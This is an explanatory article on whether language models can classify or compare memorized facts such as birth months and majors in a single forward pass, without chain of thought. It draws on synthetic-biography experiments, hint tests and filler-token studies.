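# Classifying and Comparing Stored Facts Without Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

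## What does it mean to use a stored fact without writing it down?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it on a large amount of writing, from which it learns facts, including many people's birthdays. A user can often retrieve such a fact just by asking, but it can be much harder to get the model to use the fact without first writing it down.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies, including one of an invented person named Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. A model that has learned her biography answers "October" when asked for her birth month. But the same model is unreliable when asked whether she was born in an even month if it can only answer yes or no. The correct answer is yes, because October is the tenth month. If the model writes "October" before answering,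 it is usually right.

This is odd because the task is so small. People who know Anya's birthday can do it in their heads, and Allen-Zhu and Li even suggested using such questions as a Turing test to distinguish humans from the language models of the time.

### One forward pass

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the biography experiments use the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Each month name is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. This makes birth months convenient to test, because the model can produce the whole answer in one step.

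The program first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller biography models). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in those models. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses those probabilities to pick the next token. This architecture is called a transformer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token.

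The numbers that govern all these operations are the model's parameters. Training sets them: the program predicts the next token of some text, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the true token becomes a little more likely, over and over. Developers call the long first round pretraining. Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with their answers. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned with a common economy measure, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a matrix of parameters W and learns only a correction to it:

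W′ = W + αAB

Here α is a constant, and A and B are two thin matrices. With the rank of 16 that they used in the parity and comparison tests, the correction to a 768-by-768 matrix has 24,576 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. They report that adjusting all the parameters worked even worse.

Once a model has learned Anya's birth month, that fact is stored in its parameters. It isn't stored as a line of text like "Anya, October", so the model has to work out the month from her name each time a question requires it.

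To answer directly, with no text in between, a model receives the question "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" and must give the answer as the next token. The obvious way to do this is for some layer to retrieve October, or a pattern of numbers that represents it, and for later layers to turn that pattern into a yes. Whatever the method, it has to fit into the model's twelve layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state the general limit in *Ceiling of a Task*, which is that information travels at most L steps within a pass through a model with L layers, and a longer prompt makes the computation wider but no deeper.

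A model can pass results from its late layers back to its early ones by writing them down. Once the model has produced "October", the program adds that token to the input and runs the stack again on the longer text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that this loop is the only such path in a standard transformer. The intermediate text is called chain of thought, and writing T tokens of it gives the model T passes in sequence. The theoretical gain is large. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of constant depth that may write T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve.

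The theorems don't prove that twelve layers are too few to find the parity of a month, because they concern problems in which the number of necessary steps grows with the length of the input. Anya's question takes a lookup and a parity check however it is phrased. Writing the month down gives the model another pass through the layers and also changes the input to that pass. The first pass had only Anya's name to work from, while the next has "October" in the text as a token with its own vector, just as if the person asking had typed it.

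### Recall, classification and comparison

Write a(x) for an attribute a of a person x, so that with a as birth month, a(Anya) = October. Recall means producing a(x) itself. Classification applies a function f that sorts the values into groups, and the answer is f(a(x)); if f is parity, f(October) = even. Comparison takes the same attribute of two people and applies a function g to the pair, so the answer is g(a(x), a(y)). Allen-Zhu and Li compare Anya with Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, also invented and born in September. (Their paper prints "No" as the answer to whether Anya's month is the later one. It looks like a slip.)

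Relabelling is a borderline case worth distinguishing from classification proper. If f gives each month its own name, so that October becomes 10 and September becomes 9, it doesn't group any months together, and the model only has to learn a new word for each old one.

| Task | In symbols | Question | Right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | a(x) | What is Anya's birth month? | October | 8.3% |
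| Relabelling | f(a(x)), f one-to-one | What is Anya's birth month as a number? | 10 | 8.3% |
| Classification | f(a(x)) | Was Anya born in an even month? | Yes | 50% |
| Comparison by rank | g(a(x), a(y)) | Was Anya born in a later month than Sabrina? | Yes | 54.2% |
| Comparison by subtraction | g(a(x), a(y)) | What is Anya's birth month minus Sabrina's? | 1 | 8.3% |

The chance level is the accuracy a model reaches by guessing, or by always giving the most common answer. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the birth months uniformly at random, so the chance level is 1/12, or 8.3%, for naming the month and 50% for saying whether the month's number is even or odd.

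A model that always answers "No" in the ranking task scores 54.2% without using any birthdays. Two random people share a birth month one time in twelve, and "No" is then correct because neither month is later. In the other eleven twelfths of cases, "No" is correct half the time, so the total is 1/12 + 11/24 = 13/24. In the subtraction task, always answering zero, the most common difference, is correct only one time in twelve. An accuracy of 54% would therefore be no better than giving a fixed answer when ranking months, but much better than that when subtracting them.

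### Facts in the prompt

Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4, OpenAI's large model of 2023, could say whether the sum of two numbers between 1 and 12 is even without writing the sum down. They mention this in passing and give no accuracy figure. The task is also slightly easier than it sounds, because a sum is even whenever both numbers are even or both are odd, so the model doesn't need to compute the sum. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4 was not simply bad at parity and could judge it without written steps when the question gave the numbers. The question about Anya doesn't give her month, so the model has to supply it.

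In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where the steps toward an answer do not appear in the text. His example asks a model to say immediately who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The right answer is Camilo José Cela, and to combine the two facts, the model must recall that Swift was born in 1989 without writing the year. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the result of the first lookup (the year) is needed for the second (the laureate). Anya's question needs only one personal fact and then a rule that applies to everyone.

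The term covers more than stored facts. Evans also applies it to arithmetic such as 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) when a model answers with no intermediate text. The prompt for that problem contains every number. Anya's case is harder in one respect, because the text contains neither the starting value nor the steps.

Separate evidence suggests that it matters where a fact comes from. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland (2025) gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models could generalize more flexibly from the prompt, although fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation if it belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. The study supports a general difference between facts in the prompt and facts in the parameters, but it did not measure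 performance on parity questions in particular.

### When a wrong answer counts

A model can get Anya's question right or wrong for uninteresting reasons, and random guessing would get it right half the time. In *Physics of Language Models*, the conference version of their study, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) sort the possibilities using the question of whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. A model that answers correctly may have combined "Biden was born in 1942" with "1942 is not odd", or it may have memorized the answer to a differently worded version in training, such as whether his birth year is divisible by 2. A model that answers incorrectly may not know the birth year or what "odd" means, but the interesting case is a model that knows both and still gets the answer wrong.

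A fair test must therefore meet these conditions:

- The model recalls the fact when asked for it.
- It can apply the function to a value that it is given.
- Neither the question nor an equivalent of it was in the training data.

Without the first two, a wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know the facts. Without the last, right answers prove little because the model may have memorized them, and a test with many memorized answers will make the failure look rarer than it is.

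Whether a model recalls a fact depends on how the request is phrased, so recall is harder to check than it sounds. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models new facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, only as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". In a run that covered five kinds of fact, the model produced 98.3% of the capitals correctly when completing that statement, but only 0.2% when the request looked like an entry in a list ("- Capital of X:"). For birth years, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 34.4%.

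A second model had the same training on these facts, but its earlier training had included other facts in five different forms of request. In the list form, which was new to both models, it recalled 97.0% of capitals and 98.2% of birth years. For the first model, changing only the end of the list request from a colon to "is" raised recall of capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. A claim that a model has a fact should therefore specify the wording used to request it, and a test of Anya's parity should check recall in wording close to the parity question's.

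Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may give a full birth date correctly but fail when asked for the year alone, apparently because the year always came after the month and day, as in "October 2, 1996". The month comes first, so it avoids this problem. In a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that recall improves markedly when the training text is more varied, so the parity tests use models that saw each biography in several wordings.

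The function is simpler to check. One can put the value in the prompt and ask whether October is an even month.

For a model trained on the internet, it is hard to meet the requirement that a question be new to the model. Normally only the developer can search the training text, and even a full search would have to catch every equivalent wording. For example, an article that says one politician is older than another answers a comparison question without giving either birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which comes from StrategyQA, an existing set of yes/no questions. GPT-4 gets some of these right, but we cannot tell from its answers whether it reasoned or had seen the question before. Evans acknowledges the same problem with his own examples. He says that researchers often do not know for sure, and that they look for questions a model is very unlikely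 to have memorized.

The experimenters use invented people to rule out memorized answers and shortcuts from pretraining. They write every sentence about Anya that the model will see, and they draw her name and birth date independently at random, so her name gives no clue to her birth month. They train the model on everyone's biography but fine-tune it on parity questions about only some of the people, which teaches it the function. They then test it on the rest. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses synthetic facts for the same reason.

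Tests on real celebrities do not allow this control. In Allen-Zhu and Li's test, GPT-4 gave the celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time, so it could nearly always recall them, but the researchers could not tell how many questions of the relevant kind it had seen in training.

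## Can a model classify or compare facts that it recalls almost perfectly?

Tests on invented people allow more control than tests on celebrities, and their results are mixed. Allen-Zhu and Li started with a small model that could name almost anyone's birth month and trained it to say whether the month was even. After training on examples about 10,000 people, it was right 75.9% of the time about people outside those examples, compared with 50% for guessing. With examples about 50,000 people, its accuracy rose to 95.3%. But the same kind of training had almost no effect on its ability to say whose field of study ranked higher.

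### How the experiment works

The researchers use a program to generate 100,000 fictional people. It builds each name from lists of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, then draws a birth date, birth city, university, major (field of study) and employer at random. There are 100 majors, such as Communications and Music. The draws are independent, except that everyone works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts this design for another purpose, explains that such data is useful because no fact about a person follows from the others, so a model that answers a plain question must have recalled the fact rather than worked it out.

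A biography has six sentences, one for each fact, and the program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya "was born on October 2, 1996", while Carlos Jameson Stokes "has his annual celebration on November 12, 2088". For the classification and comparison tests, each person has five biographies, each with its own wording and random sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much this variety helps recall by fine-tuning models on plain questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and testing them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the sentences in a fixed order, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five varied biographies per person, they answered 96.6% correctly.

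In their companion study of storage, Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the model keeps the facts. They trained a simple, almost linear readout to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal vectors. When the training text was varied, nearly all the information about Anya was in the vectors at her name. When it was repetitive, the information was spread over the other words of her biography, which a question about her doesn't contain.

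The main tests used a twelve-layer model with 124 million parameters and a newer method of marking each token's position than the original GPT-2's. It was pretrained only on the biographies, so it had to learn both the task and the calendar, such as October being the tenth month, from the fine-tuning examples. When asked directly about held-out people, it could correctly give nearly 100% of birth months and 97.9% of majors.

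Allen-Zhu and Li set aside 50,000 people for testing and fine-tuned on questions about 2,500 to 50,000 of the rest. Fine-tuning ran for 50,000 steps with 48 sequences per step, so it repeated even the largest set of parity questions many times. The LoRA corrections applied only to part of each attention operation and to the token vectors.

The form of the answer made no noticeable difference. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a bare "Yes", a full sentence, and an answer that began with the word "dot" repeated in a row. The repeated word gave the model more positions to compute in before answering, but the month was still not written out.

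### Recalling part of a date

Models have trouble giving a birth year on its own, and this affected which facts were suitable for the tests. On their conference slides, Allen-Zhu and Li report a model that gave full birth dates with 100% accuracy but gave the year alone correctly only 20% of the time. Guessing among the 200 possible years would be right 0.5% of the time, so the model could retrieve some of the information without the month and day as a cue.

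The order of sentences can cause a similar problem. If the biographies always name the employer before the city of work, a fine-tuned model can give the employer and then the city with 98% accuracy, according to the slides. Accuracy falls to 5% when the model has to give the city first. The employer's name, once written, is a cue for the city because each employer has only one city. Shuffling the sentences in pretraining made the models almost perfect in either order.

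Shuffling sentences doesn't help the model recall the year, because the parts of the date always stay in the same order. The model recalls the day, which comes after the month, 82.3% of the time. Months and majors are therefore best suited to testing abilities beyond recall, and most of the results concern them.

### Sorting months and majors into groups

Besides parity, Allen-Zhu and Li asked for a person's birth month modulo 6, which is the remainder after dividing the month's number by 6. For October it is 4. Majors have no natural numbering, so the researchers made up a "luckiness" score for each, from 0 for Computer Science to 99 for Music. They asked for the luckiness of a person's major modulo 5 or modulo 20. Anya studied Communications, which has a score of 28, so her answers are 3 and 8.

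The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers about held-out people, by the number of people in the fine-tuning questions.

| Question | Chance level | 2,500 people | 10,000 people | 25,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month parity | 50.0 | 60.4 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
| Month modulo 6 | 16.7 | 42.1 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 98.2 |
| Major modulo 5 | 20.0 | – | 23.6 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
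| Major modulo 20 | 5.0 | – | 9.6 | 22.6 | 33.4 |

The model learns to sort months, but it needs surprisingly many examples. Someone who could see each person's birth month would need only one example per month to learn which months are even, and would see all twelve months after about 37 random people on average. In the 10,000-person run, the model had more than 800 examples per month and still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

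This comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because each training example contains only a name and a "yes" or "no". The model has to learn both where to find the month and which months are even. Still, learning the rule was not the obstacle. In a run that also included examples with the month written out, 10,000 people were enough for the model to reach 94.2% accuracy when it wrote the month before answering.

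Majors are much harder. In the largest run, the model had about 500 examples for each major but still scored only 31.6% on a question with five possible answers.

The table also shows that, from 10,000 people upward, the model is right more often about the month modulo 6 than about its parity, even though there are six possible answers instead of two. The remainder determines parity, because even months have remainders of 0, 2 and 4. A model fine-tuned on remainders could therefore have been more accurate on parity than the model fine-tuned on parity, if its answers had been converted to even or odd. So the number of possible answers doesn't predict difficulty well here. The grouping seems to matter more. Modulo 6 puts two months in each group, while parity puts six.

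### Is the problem recall or classification?

A wrong answer about parity might mean only that the model failed to recall the month. Recall is almost perfect after fine-tuning on plain questions about 50,000 people, but a model trained on a new kind of question about only 2,500 people might still fail to recall the month when answering it.

Relabelling is a way to check, because the model must find the month but doesn't have to group months together. Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned the model to give the month as a number, and its accuracy at this measures how well it can find months after a given amount of fine-tuning.

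Suppose that a model finds the month with probability r and then applies the parity rule without error, and that it guesses whenever it fails to find the month. If c is the chance level, its expected accuracy is

r + (1 − r)c

With 10,000 people in fine-tuning, the model named the month's number correctly 91.6% of the time. If it could then silently work out whether that number was odd or even, its expected accuracy would be 95.8% (91.6% plus half of the remaining 8.4%). Its measured accuracy was 75.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li use a similar formula to explain the results with written hints, but they do not apply it to relabelling. The expected figures here are calculated from their results, and they do not report them.

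| People in fine-tuning | Month's number, measured (%) | Parity, expected (%) | Parity, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 51.5 | 75.8 | 60.4 |
| 5,000 | 74.2 | 87.1 | 67.3 |
| 10,000 | 91.6 | 95.8 | 75.9 |
| 25,000 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 86.4 |
| 50,000 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 95.3 |

With 2,500 people, weak recall accounts for most of the errors. The model could name only about half of the months as numbers, so its accuracy would have been 75.8% even if it had judged parity perfectly. With 10,000 people, recall accounts for about 4 of the 24 percentage points that the model loses, and other causes account for the remaining 20.

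The gap is large for majors. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model could give the luckiness number of a major 91.7% of the time, so it could find the major and had learned nearly the whole arbitrary list of 100 numbers. By the same formula, its expected accuracy at giving those numbers modulo 5 is 93.4%, but it scored 31.6%. For modulo 20, the expected accuracy is 92.1%, and the model scored 33.4%.

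The control has a weakness, though. The model is fine-tuned separately for each task, and a number gives it more information than a "yes". If the right answer is 10, the month must be October, but if the right answer is "yes", it could be any of six months. A yes/no answer carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among twelve equally likely months carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

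By this measure, 10,000 parity answers contain 10,000 bits, slightly more than the roughly 9,000 bits in 2,500 month numbers. A model that had learned from those 2,500 numbers would reach 75.8% on parity if it then applied the rule perfectly. The model that learned from 10,000 parity answers reached 75.9%. The figures are also close for the largest parity run, in which 50,000 parity answers led to 95.3%, while 10,000 month numbers, with about 36,000 bits, would allow 95.8%. The model's trouble with parity may therefore come largely from how little information each "yes" or "no" provides about where to find the month.

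The same explanation doesn't work for majors. In the largest run, the answers modulo 5 contain about 116,000 bits, while 10,000 luckiness numbers contain 66,000. Learning from those 10,000 numbers would allow 44.1% accuracy modulo 5, but the model scored well below that despite having more bits to learn from. Bits are only a crude measure of how much a model can learn from a training example, but neither weak recall nor the small amount of information in each answer seems to explain why the model has trouble sorting 100 majors into groups.

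### Comparing two people

Comparison requires two stored facts at once. Besides the questions about months, Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether one person's major was luckier than another's, and by how much. For example, Anya's major has a luckiness of 28 and Sabrina's has 99, so the difference is −71. The test used only pairs of held-out people.

| Question | Chance level (%) | 2,500 people | 10,000 people | 50,000 people |
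|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking months | 54.2 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 85.6 |
| Subtracting months | 8.3 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 67.2 |
| Ranking majors | 50.5 | – | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| Subtracting majors | 1.0 | – | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Imperfect recall explains little of the model's poor accuracy at subtraction. When fine-tuned on 50,000 people, the model recalled a month's number 99.4% of the time, so it should recall both numbers in a pair about 98.8% of the time. It still got nearly a third of the month subtractions wrong. For majors, it should recall both luckiness numbers about 84% of the time (91.7% squared), so subtracting them correctly would give an accuracy of at least 84%, but the measured accuracy was 1.1%.

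The ranking scores are harder to interpret than the subtraction scores, because a model can rank quite well using a fact about only one of the two people. If it recalls that Anya was born in October but nothing about Sabrina, its best guess is that Anya's month is later, since nine of the twelve months come before October. That guess is right 75% of the time, which is also the strategy's average over all twelve months and over the 100 majors. A score of 85.6% for ranking months therefore shows that the model used both months at least some of the time, but a score of 70% wouldn't.

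Subtraction has no such shortcut. Knowing only that Anya was born in October leaves twelve equally likely differences, so the model would do no better than the 8.3% it would get by always answering zero. Its 67.2% score for months must therefore come from combining two stored facts in a single forward pass.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the day of the month, and even with 50,000 people the model did little better than chance. It scored 56.7% on ranking, where always answering "No" scores 51.8%, and 4.0% on subtraction, where the baseline is 3.6%. The model recalled only 82.3% of days correctly, but at that rate it would still recall both days in a pair about 68% of the time, so poor recall can't be the main reason for these low scores either.

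### More practice at recall, and a different architecture

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated every test with a model already fine-tuned to answer plain questions about months and majors, but accuracy hardly changed. It rose from 75.9% to 76.4% for parity with 10,000 people, and fell from 53.9% to 53.6% for ranking majors with 50,000 people.

They conclude that practice at recall makes minimal difference, which is fair for classification and for majors but less so for comparing months. The practice raised accuracy at subtracting months from 67.2% to 78.1% with 50,000 people in fine-tuning, and from 46.7% to 57.0% with 25,000. The model could already name the months when asked, so perhaps the practice made them easier to use in a calculation. The experiment doesn't explain why practice would help with months and not with majors.

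Allen-Zhu and Li then repeated the tests with the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, at the same size of twelve layers. They describe the results as almost identical. The pattern is much the same, but some of the numbers are far apart:

| Task (fine-tuning on 50,000 people unless stated) | Chance level (%) | GPT-2 design (%) | Llama design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month parity, 10,000 people | 50.0 | 75.9 | 86.3 |
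| Month parity | 50.0 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Ranking months | 54.2 | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| Subtracting months | 8.3 | 67.2 | 43.7 |
| Naming a major's luckiness number | 1.0 | 91.7 | 70.5 |
| Major modulo 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| Subtracting majors | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The Llama version learned parity faster but was much worse at comparing months. The starting point can also matter a lot. With 50,000 people, prior training on recall raised the Llama version's accuracy at ranking months from 64.3% to 82.9%. The results are single percentages without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much they would change if someone repeated the training.

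The relabelling control gives the same result for majors in both designs. The Llama version named the luckiness number correctly 70.5% of the time, often enough to score 76.4% on the question modulo 5, but it scored 30.6%. For months, the gap is smaller in the Llama version than in the GPT-2 version. With 10,000 people in fine-tuning, the Llama version named the month's number often enough to score 94.6% on parity, but it scored 86.3%.

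### Five million people

To test whether the first model was too small or 50,000 people were too few, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a larger model on biographies of five million people. This model followed the design of Mistral, another family of openly released models, and had 24 layers and about 5.5 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2.

They also made the biographies more varied. Each person had five fixed texts in the first experiment, but now the program wrote a new one every time that person came up in training. Allen-Zhu and Li explain in their study of how many facts a model can store that each of the six sentences had 50 templates and the sentences could be ordered in 720 ways. That gives more than 11 trillion possible biographies per person, so the model was unlikely ever to train on the same one twice.

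Fine-tuning then used questions about as many as 2.5 million people, with the rest held out. The tests covered the day of birth and the major. These are the results of direct answers for the model without prior practice at recall:

| Question | Chance level (%) | 50,000 people | 500,000 people | 1 million people | 2.5 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking days | 51.8 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
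| Subtracting days | 3.6 | 4.4 | 25.0 | 35.1 | 49.9 |
| Ranking majors | 50.5 | 51.4 | 56.1 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| Subtracting majors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

With enough people in fine-tuning, the larger model could get half of the day subtractions right, a task that requires knowing both people's days. It also improved steadily at ranking majors. Only the subtraction of majors did not improve. Prior practice at recall raised the final scores to 73.0% for ranking majors and 3.8% for subtracting them. The subtraction score is nearly four times chance but still too low to be useful.

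The paper's text does not match these figures. Allen-Zhu and Li write that ranking 100 majors "barely outperforms random" even with 2.5 million training samples, and they make nearly the same claim about comparison in the conference version. But the table in the full paper gives 69.7% and 73.0% for ranking, about 20 points above chance. The claim is true of subtracting majors. Allen-Zhu and Li may have confused the two tasks, because the caption to their main results also gives an accuracy of 1% for "comparing" majors, which can only refer to subtraction.

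The error makes the ranking result look worse than it was, but even the correct figure doesn't show that the model could compare two majors. Both scores are below the 75% that a model could reach by considering only one person's major. Even that would require classifying the major, without chain of thought, as in or out of the luckier half of the list, so the model had learned some classification. The ranking scores don't show whether it had learned any comparison, and its subtraction results suggest that it had learned very little.

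The slides and the paper differ more on parity. The Allen-Zhu and Li slides report 50% accuracy, or "random guess", for a model that learns from half of the people and must then give the parity of a birth month directly. In the paper, such a model scored 95.3%, and even the smallest fine-tuning set, of 2,500 people, led to 60.4%. The same slide's claim about the twelve months, that 25,000 examples can give high accuracy, is much closer to the measured 86.4%.

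The slides call such tasks "impossible" (their quotation marks) without chain of thought, and the conference paper describes the weakness as inherent to language models. The experiments do show that models need a great many examples to learn to answer directly, though the number depends heavily on the task. A model that recalled nearly every birth month needed tens of thousands of examples to reliably tell whether the month was odd or even, and the same number left it near chance at ranking majors.

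But most of the results count against the stronger claim that these tasks are impossible. Accuracy at parity, month comparison and day comparison rose far above chance and was still rising at the largest numbers of people. Only the subtraction of majors stayed near chance throughout, and the experiments used only one general method for it. According to the settings that Allen-Zhu and Li list, fine-tuning always lasted 50,000 steps, so the runs with more people had more varied examples but no more training. On a different task, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) closed the gap between recalling facts and combining them in a GPT-2-like model by changing only how the facts appeared in training.

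## What changes when the model writes the fact down first?

The small model that scored near chance at ranking majors could rank them almost perfectly when it wrote the majors down first. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their classification and comparison tests with hints, which are the relevant attributes written out between the question and the answer. For a question about Anya and Sabrina's birth months, the hint is "October; September." and a yes or no follows. For a question about the difference in luckiness between their majors, the whole response is "Communications; Music. -71."

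A hint is a very short chain of thought that puts the months or majors in the text before the model answers. The model still has to apply the rule itself, because the hint doesn't include the fact that October is the tenth month or that Communications has a luckiness of 28.

During fine-tuning, each question came with a hint half of the time, so the model was trained to answer both ways. Special tokens signalled which way to answer. In the tests, the model had to write the hint itself and could get it wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li recorded how often it wrote a person's attribute correctly, which they call hint accuracy.

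These are the results for held-out people after fine-tuning on 50,000 others. In each row, the same fine-tuned model gave both kinds of answer.

| Question | Chance level (%) | Direct answer (%) | Answer after a hint (%) | Hint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month parity | 50.0 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Ranking months | 54.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Subtracting months | 8.3 | 63.0 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
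| Major modulo 5 | 20.0 | 34.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Ranking majors | 50.5 | 55.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Subtracting majors | 1.0 | 1.2 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| Subtracting days | 3.6 | 4.1 | 45.0 | 68.1 |

The model ranks two people's majors correctly 99.6% of the time when it writes the majors down first, but only 55.0% of the time when it doesn't. It has the knowledge it needs in both cases. It can recall each person's major, and it has learned which majors are luckier, because it ranks them correctly when they are named in the text. The gap arises because the model can't get from the two people's names to the answer without writing the majors in between.

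Hints also greatly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples the model needs. With hints, the small model ranked majors with 88.8% accuracy after fine-tuning on 10,000 people. The larger model that learned five million biographies never exceeded 73.2% with direct answers, even after fine-tuning on 2.5 million people.

### Predicting accuracy from recall

The formula used earlier for relabelling also predicts accuracy with hints. With h as the hint accuracy and c as the chance level, the expected accuracy on a question about one person is

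h + (1 − h)c

A comparison needs two correct hints. If errors about the two people are independent, both hints are correct with probability h², and the expected accuracy is

h² + (1 − h²)c

Allen-Zhu and Li work through two cases, both with 10,000 people in fine-tuning. For month parity, the hint accuracy was 91.0%, so the prediction is

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 0.955

The model scored 94.2%. For month subtraction, the hint accuracy was 78.1%, and 0.781² is 0.610, so the prediction is

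0.610 + 0.390 × 0.083 = 0.642

The model scored 61.5%. In the same two runs, its direct answers were right 80.3% and 17.4% of the time.

The model's scores don't fall well below these predictions, as they would if it often misapplied the rule after a correct hint. Nearly all the errors that remain after it writes the facts down are therefore errors of recall. The same is true for days of birth. The model wrote only 68.1% of days correctly, which predicts 48.3% accuracy at subtracting them, and it scored 45.0%.

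The formula is only approximate, because a wrong hint doesn't always reduce the model to guessing. If the model writes November instead of October for Anya, her month is still later than Sabrina's. So ranking scores are a little higher than predicted (for months with 10,000 people, the predicted score is 85.5% and the actual score is 87.7%).

The formula fails for subtracting majors with 10,000 people. The hint accuracy was 82.5%, which predicts 68.4% accuracy on the answer, but the model got only 21.6%. It usually wrote both majors correctly and then got the difference wrong. In a separate run with the same number of people, the model wrote 79.0% of majors correctly and gave 78.7% of their luckiness numbers correctly, which suggests that knowing the luckiness numbers wasn't the main obstacle. The model apparently hadn't yet learned to subtract one from another. With 50,000 people it had,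 and the formula works again, predicting 98.6% against a measured 98.4%.

### Little of the practice carries over to direct answers

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that training a model with hints doesn't improve its answers without them, which is nearly right. Adding hinted examples raised direct accuracy on month parity by 2 to 5 points at every size of fine-tuning set. With 50,000 people, it raised direct accuracy at ranking majors from 53.9% to 55.0%, but lowered it at subtracting months from 67.2% to 63.0%. The Llama version gained more at ranking months, going from 61.4% to 75.3% with 25,000 people. Hinted examples replaced about half the direct ones, so the small gains are slightly better than they look, but they are still tiny compared with the effect of writing a hint at test time.

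The parity result also weakens an explanation the direct-answer tests left open: that a "yes" or "no" gives the model too little information about where to find the month. A hinted example names the month. After 10,000 people, the model could write the month correctly 91.0% of the time, so direct accuracy should have been close to 95.5% if finding the month had been the only obstacle, but it was 80.3%.

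Combining hinted examples with prior practice at recall didn't help either. Direct accuracy was 79.9% for parity with 10,000 people and 55.0% for ranking majors with 50,000. Recall practice had helped with subtracting months, but adding hinted examples cut that score from 78.1% to 69.1%.

A plausible reason is that the two kinds of example teach different things. When a hint contains the token "October", the model can learn parity as a fact about that token. A direct example has no such token, and training reinforces any parameter change that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not it reuses what the model learned from hints.

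### Dots in place of the fact

Writing the month first gives the model both new text and extra computation. To separate the two, researchers replace the chain of thought with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which carry no information. The biography experiments used a repeated "dot" as filler, and Allen-Zhu and Li report that it had no effect but give no figures.

There is a theoretical reason to expect dots to help little. Like a longer prompt, they make the computation wider but no deeper, because each dot is the same whatever the model computed at the previous one.

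Extra parallel computation can still help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer model to say whether any three items in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position. The addition ignores carries and keeps only the last digit of each sum. This task splits into many small, independent sums, so each dot the model is given before answering can handle a different pair of items. With twelve items, the model scored 66% when it answered directly, close to chance, and 100% with dots.

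The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples had the pairwise sums written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, using lists of fourteen items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than with direct answers. They also tried training on written steps in which later steps depended on earlier ones. In eight of nine runs, this training didn't transfer to dots, and in the ninth the model barely used them.

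The biography experiment had neither advantage. The model had to find the month before it could judge its parity, and no example showed the model what to compute at each "dot". So filler's failure there doesn't show whether it could help a model with more layers or different training.

Large models of 2023 didn't benefit from filler either: Pfau and colleagues cite null results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. More recent models sometimes benefit. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition math problems without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% if it first processed a sequence of numbers.

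Those problems put the necessary facts in the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) also tested stored facts, using large models with public parameters. One kind of question adds a number to a stored fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these from 54% to about 72%. Another kind adds two stored facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and has the same form as a comparison by subtraction, g(a(x), a(y)). Filler helped less here, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, gained nothing on addition.

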